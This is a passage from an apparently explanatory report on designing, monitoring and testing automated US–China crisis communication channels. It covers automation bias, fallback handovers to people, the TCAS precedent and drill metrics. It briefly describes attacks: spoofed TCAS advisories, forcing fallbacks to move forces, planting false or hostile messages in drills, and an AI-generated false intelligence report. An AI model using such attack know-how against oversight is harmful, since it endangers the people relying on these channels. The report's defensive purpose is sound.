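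In both experiments, the "AI" was only a label on a one-word answer. A current language model can also produce arguments for its advice, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. In a newer randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes other newer tests, including some in healthcare, in which human experts often struggled to recognise and recover from an AI system's mistakes. None of this research tested duty officers in a crisis, but a reviewer will probably challenge fewer drafts if each challenge means opening three screens.

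Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders will defer to language models because the models seem to reason and weigh right and wrong as a person would. They add that the models lack these abilities, which is debatable for the best current ones. The worry applies even if the models have them, because a system that reasons well can still be wrong about what a rival intends, and its record of success would make an officer more reluctant to overrule it.

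### When advisers distrusted the machine

Wehsener and colleagues saw the opposite problem in a tabletop exercise that IST ran for their 2023 report. Policy specialists and AI researchers played advisers to a national leader in a crisis among four invented countries. The AI systems had a larger role each round. At first they processed separate streams of data, then they combined the streams, and later they advised on decisions and helped choose targets.

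Players trusted human sources more than machine ones, although the organisers didn't measure by how much. Policy specialists tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand. Some players pointed out that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report, but not how much to doubt an algorithm's output. Others replied that people probably overrate human intelligence reports. Some players were willing to leave the AI systems running in the crisis to see how well they did, but not to rely on them.

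The exercise and the aircraft experiments don't necessarily conflict. The advisers had AI researchers in the room and time to argue about imaginary systems that might help start a nuclear war, while the survey participants had seconds and nobody to ask. A crisis channel could easily have both problems, with duty officers who approve whatever appears on the screen and leaders who dismiss what the officers send them. The exercise also took place before most officials had used a language model at work, so the advisers' successors may be less suspicious.

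### What over-trust and under-trust do to a channel

Either mistake can affect messages in both directions:

| | Incoming messages | Outgoing messages |
|---|---|---|
| Too much trust | An officer accepts a false reading and raises the alert. | An officer approves a threat that no official intended. |
| Too little trust | An officer ignores a true notice that a craft is out of control. | An officer holds back a true warning until it is too late. |

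Accurate messages can lead officers to trust the system, and a run of false alarms can destroy that trust. A rival could exploit either tendency by sending accurate reports for a year before a false one, or by sending so many trivial alerts that officers stop reading them.

Time pressure makes people rely on whatever answer is already available. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, though those rounds combined different time limits with more hidden features, so time alone may not explain it. But a frightened crew may rely on its own answer rather than the machine's. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University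 research centre, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

A system's display can also obscure good information. When ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off and the crew put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. A computer voice warned them of the stall, but so many other alerts appeared that they didn't recognise what was happening. CSET describes this as a failure of design as well as of piloting. Showing an officer every doubtful reading could therefore make the important one harder to find.

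### Petrov and the Patriot missile

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine took place just after midnight on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the country was on alert for retaliation, as Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None*. Oko then reported four more missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

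Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. He also admitted that he hadn't been certain. His reasons are instructive because none of them came from the system that raised the alarm. An officer who knew only that the system rated its warning as highly reliable would have had little reason to doubt it.

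Whether Petrov prevented a war, as people often claim, is less clear. He didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. His reasoning could have failed on another night, because an attacker trying to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger strike might well have started with a few missiles.

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is the usual example of the opposite mistake. It can wait for an operator's approval before firing or fire automatically unless an operator stops it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the soldiers followed their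 rules for self-defence. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power, although it appeared to the aircrew to be working.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, describes what happened next. Commanders wanted a "second look" before any further launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby. Then the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, apparently because of radar interference. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

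The Army had added a human check but still lost an aircraft because the officer didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do. A crisis channel could have the same flaw if an officer opens a queue of drafts to read them and the software treats this as permission to send. Reviewers need to know exactly which action releases a message, and no other action should release it.

The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, this reaction to trusting the system too much could have led to more deaths than the original mistakes.

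### What single cases can prove

Investigators disagree about why the Patriot crews went wrong. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, criticised the system's displays, software, operating rules and rote training, according to CSET's summary of its review. Hawley also blames the Army for trusting the automation naively after the 1991 Gulf War. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the inquiry had found several contributory factors in the Tornado's loss but no single cause. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the accidents to the software's development, when the contractors writing it had too little contact with the soldiers who would use it.

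Researchers disagree in a similar way about the *Vincennes*. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected the correct identification. CSET suggests that the crew didn't take it in, while Ding again emphasises decisions about software. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Training officers to trust the system more would help a crew that rejected a correct reading, but not one that never took it in.

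Single cases can prove that a failure is possible and show how it can happen, but not how often it does, because nobody has comparable records of all the times when an operator agreed with a machine and was right. They also come from a biased sample. Petrov is famous because he doubted an alarm that was false, whereas nobody notices an officer who doubts a routine false alarm that a colleague is about to cancel anyway.

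Even the basic facts about a strike can be hard to establish. In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system that American forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the strike can't yet count as evidence of automation bias.

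### Helping reviewers judge for themselves

The easiest remedy is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. The practice also leaves a record of how often officers change their minds and whether the changes are improvements. But it doesn't eliminate over-reliance. All the participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw any advice, and the young civilians still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. Officers who see the machine's answer first might follow wrong advice more often.

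Recording a judgement first works only if officers have something to judge. In 1979, direct sensor readings let officers dismiss NORAD's false alarm. An American officer reviewing a report about the stray craft should likewise see its last radio contact and radar track, as well as the label "malfunction". More data isn't always better, as the Air France crew found. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone, and can otherwise increase it. Designers should therefore choose the two or three readings most likely to differ if the machine is wrong, and put those beside its conclusion. (If the readings all come from sensors that one spoof can deceive, the officer will be deceived too.)

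A second team that never sees the machine's advice offers more independence. In the earlier example, the compliant officer let through 350 errors out of 500. The table shows what a second review would add, if a colleague with the same screen accepts 90% of the remaining errors and a separate team misses 20% of them:

| Review | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One compliant officer | 350 |
| The same officer, then a colleague who sees the same screen and the first approval | 315 |
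| The same officer, then a team without the tool | 70 |

The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the errors that fool the first officer are likely to be harder than average. A second team is also expensive. A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four officers working 40 hours each can cover. A team of three posts therefore needs about 13 people, before allowing for leave. A government could save money by using this team only for threats, offers and warnings of attack, and letting one officer review routine notices. The team would still need regular practice on ordinary traffic to keep its skills.

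The government must also decide in advance what happens when the two teams disagree, or the senior officer may side with the machine. If they disagree about an outgoing threat, the rule could be not to send it. If they disagree about an incoming warning, an officer could ask the other side about it before anyone raises the alert. Holding back is a poor rule for an outgoing safety notice, because a false notice is easy to withdraw, while a missing one could lead the destroyer to open fire.

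People can judge independently of the machine's advice only if they have time. In the IST exercise, players argued that AI in nuclear command systems should give leaders more time to check for false alarms and deception. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, also think that well-designed automation could do this, although they warn that officers may surrender their judgement to it in a crisis. If software on a crisis channel cuts the drafting and translation of a notice from eight minutes to one, and the craft is ten minutes from the destroyer, the officers have nine minutes left instead of two. A government that demands an instant reply loses the seven minutes gained.

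One side can't protect this time on its own, because a rival may read a pause as a refusal or as cover for an attack. The two governments could agree on a minimum time for each type of message, such as five minutes for an offer, during which neither side would treat silence as an answer. Some messages can't wait that long. Two craft seconds from colliding need to turn automatically, and asking an officer to approve the turn would only create the appearance of control. For those cases, people have to use their judgement earlier, when they agree on the permitted moves.

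## Stopping the exchange and handing over to people

When two craft automatically turn away from each other, each turn reduces the need for another. Other automatic replies have the opposite effect. If the American system answers every Chinese move with a slightly larger one, and the Chinese system does the same, the exchange can become dangerous before an officer has finished reading how it began.

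### How small replies build up

Suppose each system answers the other's last step with one 1.2 times as large. The size of a step might be the number of craft a navy sends towards a disputed reef. A round trip, meaning one reply from each side, multiplies the size by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The table compares this with an exchange in which each reply is only 0.8 times as large, if a round trip takes 20 seconds:

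| Round trips | Time | Size with replies of 1.2 | Size with replies of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0:00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0:20 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1:00 | 2.99 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1:40 | 6.19 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 2:20 | 12.84 | 0.04 |

At 1.2, the exchange passes ten times its original size in under two and a half minutes. At 0.8, it dies out.

Whether the exchange grows depends on the two systems' factors multiplied together, so one restrained system can be enough to stop the growth. If the American system replies at 1.2 and the Chinese one at 0.8, each round trip multiplies the size by 0.96, and the exchange slowly shrinks. For the exchange to shrink when a rival replies at 1.2, the other system has to stay below about 0.83.

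The two systems can escalate even if neither government chose an aggressive rule. If both are set to match the other side's craft one for one, but each side's sensors overcount by 20%, each will deploy 1.2 craft for every one the other side deploys, while its designers believe it is only matching them. Overcounting is likely because militaries would usually rather overestimate a threat than miss one.

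Requiring officers to approve each reply might not change the factors. But if approval stretched each round trip to ten minutes, seven round trips would take 70 minutes instead of two, and someone would have time to telephone.

Real escalation is less smooth than this, because a navy has a limited number of craft to send and a crisis can jump from a warning to a shot in one step. In a 2025 essay, researchers at SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict, describe a more realistic version. One state's AI agent attacks computer networks and another state's agent defends them. Each learns that aggressive methods work better, leading to a spiral of cyberattacks. The scenario is plausible, but the researchers don't report an experiment in which it happened.

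### The Flash Crash and the five-second pause

The best-known real case of automated systems driving each other's actions happened in the stock market. On May 6, 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, which cites the regulators' official report.

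Each minute, the program tried to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. But high volume didn't mean that there were many willing buyers, because high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling raised the volume, which allowed the program to sell more.

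Within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no trade could go through until an auction had set a new starting price. Prices steadied and began to recover, even though the program kept selling for about five more minutes.

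Researchers disagree about how much the algorithms triggered each other's trading. SIPRI blames escalating interactions between high-speed traders and puts the cost at about $1 trillion, although most prices had recovered within half an hour. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-speed traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. Together, these firms and other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. On this evidence, the crash happened mostly because a badly designed selling algorithm overwhelmed a thin market. The feedback loop between volume and selling was real, but it is a weaker precedent for two escalating systems than SIPRI suggests.

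The trading halts are more useful evidence. Individual shares kept falling after the five-second pause because it covered only the futures contract. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed its own trading in some shares, but other exchanges had not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators initially suspected that slowing one exchange alone had made matters worse. That June, regulators approved a uniform rule requiring every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

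A crisis channel could copy two features of these halts. The pause stopped trades while letting traders keep sending orders, and the later rule applied everywhere at once. However, nobody can impose a halt on two states as an exchange can on its traders, and a crisis has no single number, like a share price, that could trigger one. When shares become cheap enough, buyers return because they expect a profit, but a navy whose ship has been hit has more reason to fight, and it can use a pause to move its forces. The crash therefore supports having a halt, but gives no reason to expect that a crisis would calm down by itself afterwards.

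### The fallback, step by step

Nobody can impose a halt on two governments, so they have to agree on one in advance. The table gives a possible timetable if the automated channel fails while the stray American craft is ten minutes from the Chinese destroyer. The times are illustrative and don't come from any real agreement.

| Minutes | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | | The last regular test signal arrives. |
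| 0:40 | Detect | A monitor counts four missed signals. |
| 0:41 | Freeze | Both systems stop starting automated actions. |
| 1:00 | Tell the other side | Each side sends a signed notice on every working link that people are taking over. |
| 2:00 | Switch links | Duty officers open the backup link. |
| 3:00 | Identify the people in charge | The officers prove who they are and state what they may decide. |
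| 4:00 to 20:00 | Reconcile records | They deal with the stray craft, then compare what each side sent and received. |
| 20:00 or later | Restart | Officers on both sides approve, and functions return one at a time. |

If the systems send test signals every ten seconds and 1% are lost at random, three in a row will go missing about once every four months, and four in a row about once in 32 years. Waiting ten more seconds for a fourth missed signal before handing over to people would therefore prevent nearly all accidental handovers. Real losses come in clusters, because a storm can cut a link for several minutes, so accidental handovers would happen more often than these figures suggest.

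A link can also fail in only one direction. The American system might receive every Chinese signal and detect no fault while its own signals are being lost. Each signal should therefore include the number of the last one received from the other side. If that number stops rising, both sides know about the fault.

Test signals show only that the program sending them is running. A malfunctioning AI system might send them perfectly while reporting the stray craft 20 kilometres from where radar shows it, so contradictory data should also start the fallback. A simple program separate from the AI should check for contradictions, since a faulty system can't be relied on to detect its own fault. Officers on either side should also be able to start the fallback without giving a reason.

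A **freeze** should mean that the systems start nothing new, while craft that are already moving apart finish doing so. A craft that stops at sea is still a hazard, and one that halts halfway through a turn may cause the collision it was avoiding. Neither system should wait for the other to confirm before it freezes. Computer scientists proved long ago that two parties on an unreliable link can't be certain they have agreed, however many confirmations they exchange, because the last one may have been lost.

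**The side that stops the exchange should tell the other side and switch to a backup link.** The notice needs fixed wording, such as "Automated channel stopped. People taking over. No change in our intentions." That side should send it on the faulty channel as well as the backup, in case the fault is only partial. The backup should use different cables, power and software, or a single fault could disable both.

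A person who joins an emergency call may not be able to help. Walker and Wehsener quote an account of the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which NORAD asked three times for a representative of the American aviation authority to join an emergency call. The person who joined about 15 minutes later knew nothing about emergency procedures and couldn't reach colleagues who did. Walker and Wehsener recommend settling beforehand who decides to communicate, who writes the message and who sends it. An officer might have written authority to order a craft home or promise a five-minute hold, but need a named superior's approval for anything more.

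The officers have to deal with the stray craft first, because it will reach the destroyer at minute ten. They can then reconcile their records by comparing message numbers. If the American side sent messages up to 218 and the Chinese side received them only up to 215, the last three are in doubt. Message 216 may have promised to turn another craft east, in which case the Americans have been keeping a promise that the Chinese never saw.

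Both sides should have to agree before the exchange restarts, although either can stop it alone. The systems should delete messages that were waiting when the channel failed, since an old offer could arrive after the facts have changed. Test signals and notices can resume before position data, and automated manoeuvres should resume last.

### What silence should mean

Silence on an automated channel is weak evidence of an attack, because equipment fails far more often than wars begin and a careful attacker has good reason to keep test signals running until the last moment. Walker and Wehsener describe a 1961 accident in which the link between NORAD and the headquarters of the American bomber force failed. Officers there lost contact with three early-warning radar stations and wondered whether an attack had begun. Their fear was reasonable, because communications are often an early target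 in war.

The two governments could agree to treat silence only as a sign that the channel isn't working, and not as consent, refusal or a threat. Its only automatic consequence would be the handover to people. A government might still privately suspect hostile intent, but the agreement would at least give its officers something to do other than raise the alert level.

The two sides need a rule for promises that are under way when the link fails. Suppose the Chinese side has promised to hold fire for ten minutes and the link fails after four. If the Americans think the promise has lapsed and the Chinese think it still applies, the Americans may fire at a force that is keeping its word. A sensible rule is that accepted promises last until their stated end, while unanswered offers lapse.

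Silence from a person can be accidental too. On September 11, 2001, President Vladimir Putin was worried about the raised alert level of American forces and tried to call President George W. Bush, but the White House couldn't connect the call to Bush's aircraft. Russia would have been wrong to treat the missed call as a refusal. The risk reduction centre gave Moscow another way to learn what the alert meant that day.

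### Should only calming steps be automatic?

If automated systems were allowed to take only steps that reduce the danger, every reply would be smaller than the last, and the exchange would die out as it does at 0.8. The systems could turn craft away, slow them down or send notices, while any step towards a fight would need an officer. This is a good starting rule, but it has three difficulties.

A step that looks calming to one side can alarm the other. For example, a ship that switches off its targeting radar may be showing restraint or trying to hide. The governments would have to list the permitted steps by name, because two systems can interpret "calming" differently.

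A rival could also exploit automatic withdrawal by provoking one retreat after another and occupying the vacated space, just as it could herd a craft that always turns away. One remedy is to limit how far a craft may withdraw before an officer decides what to do next. Another is to have both sides withdraw by the same distance, which each can check with its own radar.

The hardest objection is that a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to defend itself. No navy would accept a rule that disarmed a ship's automatic defences, and such a rule would probably be unsafe. The restriction should therefore apply only to what the channel can trigger. A ship could still shoot down a missile that its own sensors had detected, but no message from the rival, and no sudden silence, could cause it to fire. The ship's sensors could still be wrong, and the channel can't remove that risk.

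### Forcing a fallback on purpose

In the sample timetable, an attacker can stop the automated exchange for 20 minutes by blocking test signals for only 40 seconds. Three such attacks an hour would keep it stopped. The attacker might be a third party that wants a war, or the rival itself, hoping to move ships while the other side's officers are still identifying themselves.

How much time an attacker gains by forcing a fallback depends on what the freeze covers. A navy can keep watching and defending itself if the freeze covers only actions that depend on the channel, but a freeze that also stopped its own patrols and sensors would let an opponent blind it by forcing a fallback. Each side should also record the positions of nearby forces when the fallback starts. If a rival then moves ten ships during a supposed technical fault, officers can compare the recorded positions with later ones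 and ask for an explanation.

An attacker may trigger the fallback mainly to move people onto the backup link, rather than to cause delay. If the backup is an ordinary telephone, a cloned voice could succeed where a forged message on the main channel would have failed. Checks on the backup therefore have to be as strict as those on the main channel, even when officers are in a hurry. But the fallback should not be very difficult to start, or officers would hesitate to use it when the danger was real.

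### How two aircraft agree which one climbs

For decades, civil aviation has used machines that coordinate manoeuvres with each other. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each will be at its closest. At cruising height, it warns the pilots about 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend.

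The two aircraft have to choose opposite directions. FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, explains how they do it:

1. One aircraft usually identifies the threat slightly earlier. Its system checks that the other hasn't already sent a choice.
2. It chooses a direction, such as "climb", and sends that choice to the other aircraft.
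3. The other system rules out climbing and orders its pilots to descend.
4. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher identity number reverses its order.

Each aircraft's identity number is fixed in advance, so the systems can break ties without negotiating. Their messages are also very simple, since they only have to agree on which aircraft goes up and which goes down. Pilots should respond within five seconds, or within two and a half seconds if the instruction changes.

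TCAS also announces the end of an encounter, with a voice saying "Clear of Conflict" when the danger has passed. If an order disappears without that announcement, for example because the system has switched to a more limited mode, pilots must not assume they are safe. A crisis channel could likewise require an explicit message to end a hold or a manoeuvre.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft bound for Brussels approached each other at the same height over southern Germany. TCAS worked correctly in both aircraft, but they collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The table shows the last 50 seconds, based on the German accident investigators' account in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) and the timeline in FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

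| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic. | TCAS warns of traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich orders a descent. | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew continues the descent it has just begun. | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend. | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent. |
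| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb. | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide. | The aircraft collide. |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know what TCAS had ordered in either cockpit. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from their left.

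Both crews were following their own instructions. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, while the Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to obey TCAS even against a controller's orders. In its guide, the manufacturer described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control but elsewhere urged pilots to follow it. Either rule might have worked if everyone had used it, and the planes would have moved apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

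The accident also shows how several human safeguards can fail together. The Zurich controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had switched off the visual collision alert on his screen, and nothing there indicated that it was off. The same work had disconnected the main telephone lines, and the backup telephone had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through. The main lines came back less than a minute before the aircraft collided, and nobody answered the four calls that then came in.

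Regulators had already had a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend and ignored a TCAS order to climb. The last-second dive to avoid the other aircraft seriously injured nine people. Japan made its recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

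### The rule of precedence and its price

ICAO strengthened its procedures in 2003 to stress that pilots should follow a resolution advisory and never manoeuvre against it. American guidance now ranks advisories above a controller's instructions but below warnings of a stall, dangerous wind or the ground. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller must not contradict it and is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others. That responsibility resumes when the crew returns to its assigned height or the controller has re-established separation in another agreed way.

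TCAS takes priority over people for less than a minute and for only one small movement, when pilots and controllers have too little time to consult. Control then returns to people. A crisis channel could divide authority in the same way. Agreed collision-avoidance turns would override an officer's last-second order, and officers would decide everything that can wait for them. Both sides would need to adopt the same order of priority. If an American craft follows the machines' agreement while a Chinese captain follows an admiral's contrary order, they could repeat the mistake made over Überlingen.

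The comparison is limited because both crews in an aircraft encounter want to avoid a collision, while one navy may want the other to give way. Aviation also still lacks an automatic link to tell controllers about an advisory, more than 20 years after the German investigators recommended developing one. An automated crisis channel should send each machine's order to the supervising officers as soon as the machine issues it.

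Automatic obedience also makes false orders more dangerous. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, a notice that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published in January 2025, describes two weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated in a laboratory. An attacker with suitable radio equipment can make nonexistent aircraft appear on a pilot's display and may be able to trigger false advisories. No fix was available for this weakness. An attacker can also pose as a ground station and send a command that lowers the system's sensitivity until it stops issuing advisories. The command is meant to reduce unnecessary alerts near some airports, according to OPSGROUP's *DC False Alerts*. Newer equipment fixes the second weakness.

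CISA considered attacks outside a laboratory unlikely and knew of none. A false advisory should also usually do little harm, because a typical one moves an aircraft by only 300 to 500 feet. That makes it reasonable for pilots to obey without checking. A crisis channel faces more capable attackers, so immediate obedience should be required only for similarly small movements. The second weakness shows the risk of convenience features, since any command that lets an operator silence a safety system could let an attacker do the same.

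### Will anyone answer?

The fallback depends on people being available, and the record between Washington and Beijing is discouraging. Hotline calls went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. Karson and Koh report that China also left the military telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States. China hadn't formally suspended the link in either case.

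The balloon is an especially useful test because it drifted for days, which left plenty of time to talk. A faster channel would therefore have made little difference.

The military link's 48-hour notice period would be a problem even if both sides were willing to talk. At 20 seconds per round trip, two automated systems could complete 8,640 round trips in that time. The sample timetable allows three minutes to put identified officers in contact, so the military link is useless as a fallback unless the two sides change its rules.

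Some of the reluctance seems to be deliberate. Walker and Wehsener cite the analyst Tong Zhao's view that Chinese officials fear rivals will use crisis channels to spread disinformation. Steins describes a Chinese paper on nuclear risk that supports better communication only once broader security conditions improve, which could delay it until it is least needed. Silence can also be a way to apply pressure, and new equipment wouldn't remove any of these motives.

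These few cases don't prove that Beijing will never answer. General Milley's reported reassurance in 2020 went over the military link, so the link can work when both sides want it to. The crisis communications agreement announced in 2026 may also help, although neither government has published response times for it. Steins recommends voluntary standards that include answering at any hour, and regular exchanges to keep the links familiar.

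Until there is better evidence, a fallback needs a plan for when nobody answers. The calling side could keep its automated actions frozen, repeat its message through the embassy and other links, and make a public statement if the danger is urgent. The freeze must also leave its forces in a state that is safe for as long as the silence may last. If a craft has fuel for six hours and the human link takes 48, the craft should return home by default instead of waiting near the destroyer for instructions. If a government can't arrange a safe default for an action, it probably shouldn't automate that action.

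### CATALINK as a simple backup

IST, the think tank behind several of these studies of crisis links, aims to develop a last-resort way for leaders to communicate through its CATALINK initiative. Steins, writing for IST, describes a network of this general kind that would pass short messages between many points by satellite, radio relay and ground stations, so that if one route failed, a message could take another. The equipment would withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which can destroy ordinary electronics, and would work without GPS or the internet. The network would supplement existing hotlines.

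The best argument for a device that only sends short messages is its simplicity. It has fewer parts that can fail than an AI system and can be attacked in fewer ways. It would also share little with the automated channel, so one fault would be less likely to disable both.

On a slow link, however, a digital signature can take much longer to send than the message it authenticates. At 100 bits a second, a 200-character message would take 16 seconds, but the standard lattice-based quantum-resistant signature, which is at least 2,420 bytes long, would add more than three minutes. Officers could instead use short one-time codes that embassies had delivered in advance. A 128-bit code would take just over a second to send. Since both sides would hold the codes, neither could later prove to others who had sent a message, but this matters less when the aim is to reach someone quickly.

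To build the network, states would also have to trust equipment that a rival or its allies may have handled. Walker and Wehsener list distrust of such equipment among the reasons governments avoid crisis links. Adding members would give messages more routes, but more governments would have to agree on the design and attackers would have more places to break in. Staff could also forget how to use a link kept only for emergencies unless they practised on it.

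The network would be worth having as protection against technical failure. It might have helped Putin reach Bush in 2001, if Bush's aircraft had carried a terminal. Officials in Beijing probably still wouldn't have answered during the balloon crisis. But if their terminal had sent an automatic receipt, American officers would at least have known that their message had arrived.

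## Exercising the channel and judging whether it is ready

A written fallback plan can't show whether an officer with the right authority will answer the backup link at three in the morning, so somebody has to call and find out. An evaluator deciding whether to approve an automated channel, perhaps for a defence ministry, therefore needs to know what to measure and how far to trust a good result.

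### What to measure

Five figures cover most of the ways a channel can fail, though each can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | How to count it | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False messages accepted | Share of planted false messages that someone or something acts on | A system that rejects everything scores a perfect zero. |
| True messages rejected | Share of genuine messages that the system blocks or an officer dismisses | A system that accepts everything scores a perfect zero. |
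| Time to a competent person | Minutes until someone replies who understands the message and has authority to act | An average can hide the one call that nobody answered. |
| Messages read alike | Share of test messages for which both sides report the same meaning and next step | Two systems that call nearly everything routine will usually agree. |
| Successful handovers | Share of drills in which people take over in time and no new automated action starts | Officers who expect a drill are already at their desks. |

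A message can be false even if nobody forged it. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN report discussed in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). It's hard to know whether an interception would have led to war, but the false report got past a human analyst and influenced people who could move forces. An evaluator should therefore count a false message as accepted once someone starts acting on it, even if every signature along the way was valid.

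The two error rates also have to be judged against the share of the channel's messages that will be false. Suppose a system accepts 3% of false messages and rejects 5% of true ones. If only 10 messages in 10,000 are false, it will stop nine or ten of those, along with about 500 true ones. Nearly every rejection that reaches an officer will be a mistake, so the officer will soon learn to overrule them all.

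Average answer times are close to useless. If officers answer 19 calls after one minute each and the twentieth after 48 hours, the average is almost two and a half hours and the median is one minute. It is more useful to know that 95% of the calls reached a competent person within the time limit, and to find out why the twentieth did not. The limit has to be short. Baptista and Chen (2026) write in the Reuters report *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to make a decision.

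### From solo tests to surprise drills

Each side should begin by testing its own system alone, because faults are easiest to fix before a rival has seen them. The American side would feed its system forged messages, hostile text and unfamiliar events, with a second American team playing the Chinese. It would also practise the handover with its own officers. These tests can measure four of the five figures, at least roughly, but they can't show whether the Chinese would read a message the same way.

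A shared test set of invented events can check whether the two systems label messages the same way. Each government should write half of the events and keep some of its half secret until the day of the test, or engineers may tune their system to the known answers. Serious events need a separate score, because two systems that each labelled 95% of messages "routine" at random would still agree about 90% of the time.

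Joint drills come next, using the real link and real officers, with faults that each side plants without telling the other's crew. One side might replay an old "no launch detected", give a distance in yards, or report the stray craft 20 kilometres from where the exercise radar shows it. Before the drill, the two sides can exchange a digest of their lists of planted faults, and reveal the lists afterwards. Neither can then pass off a real mistake as a planted one. (Each list needs some random characters, or the other side could guess its contents and check the guess against the digest.)

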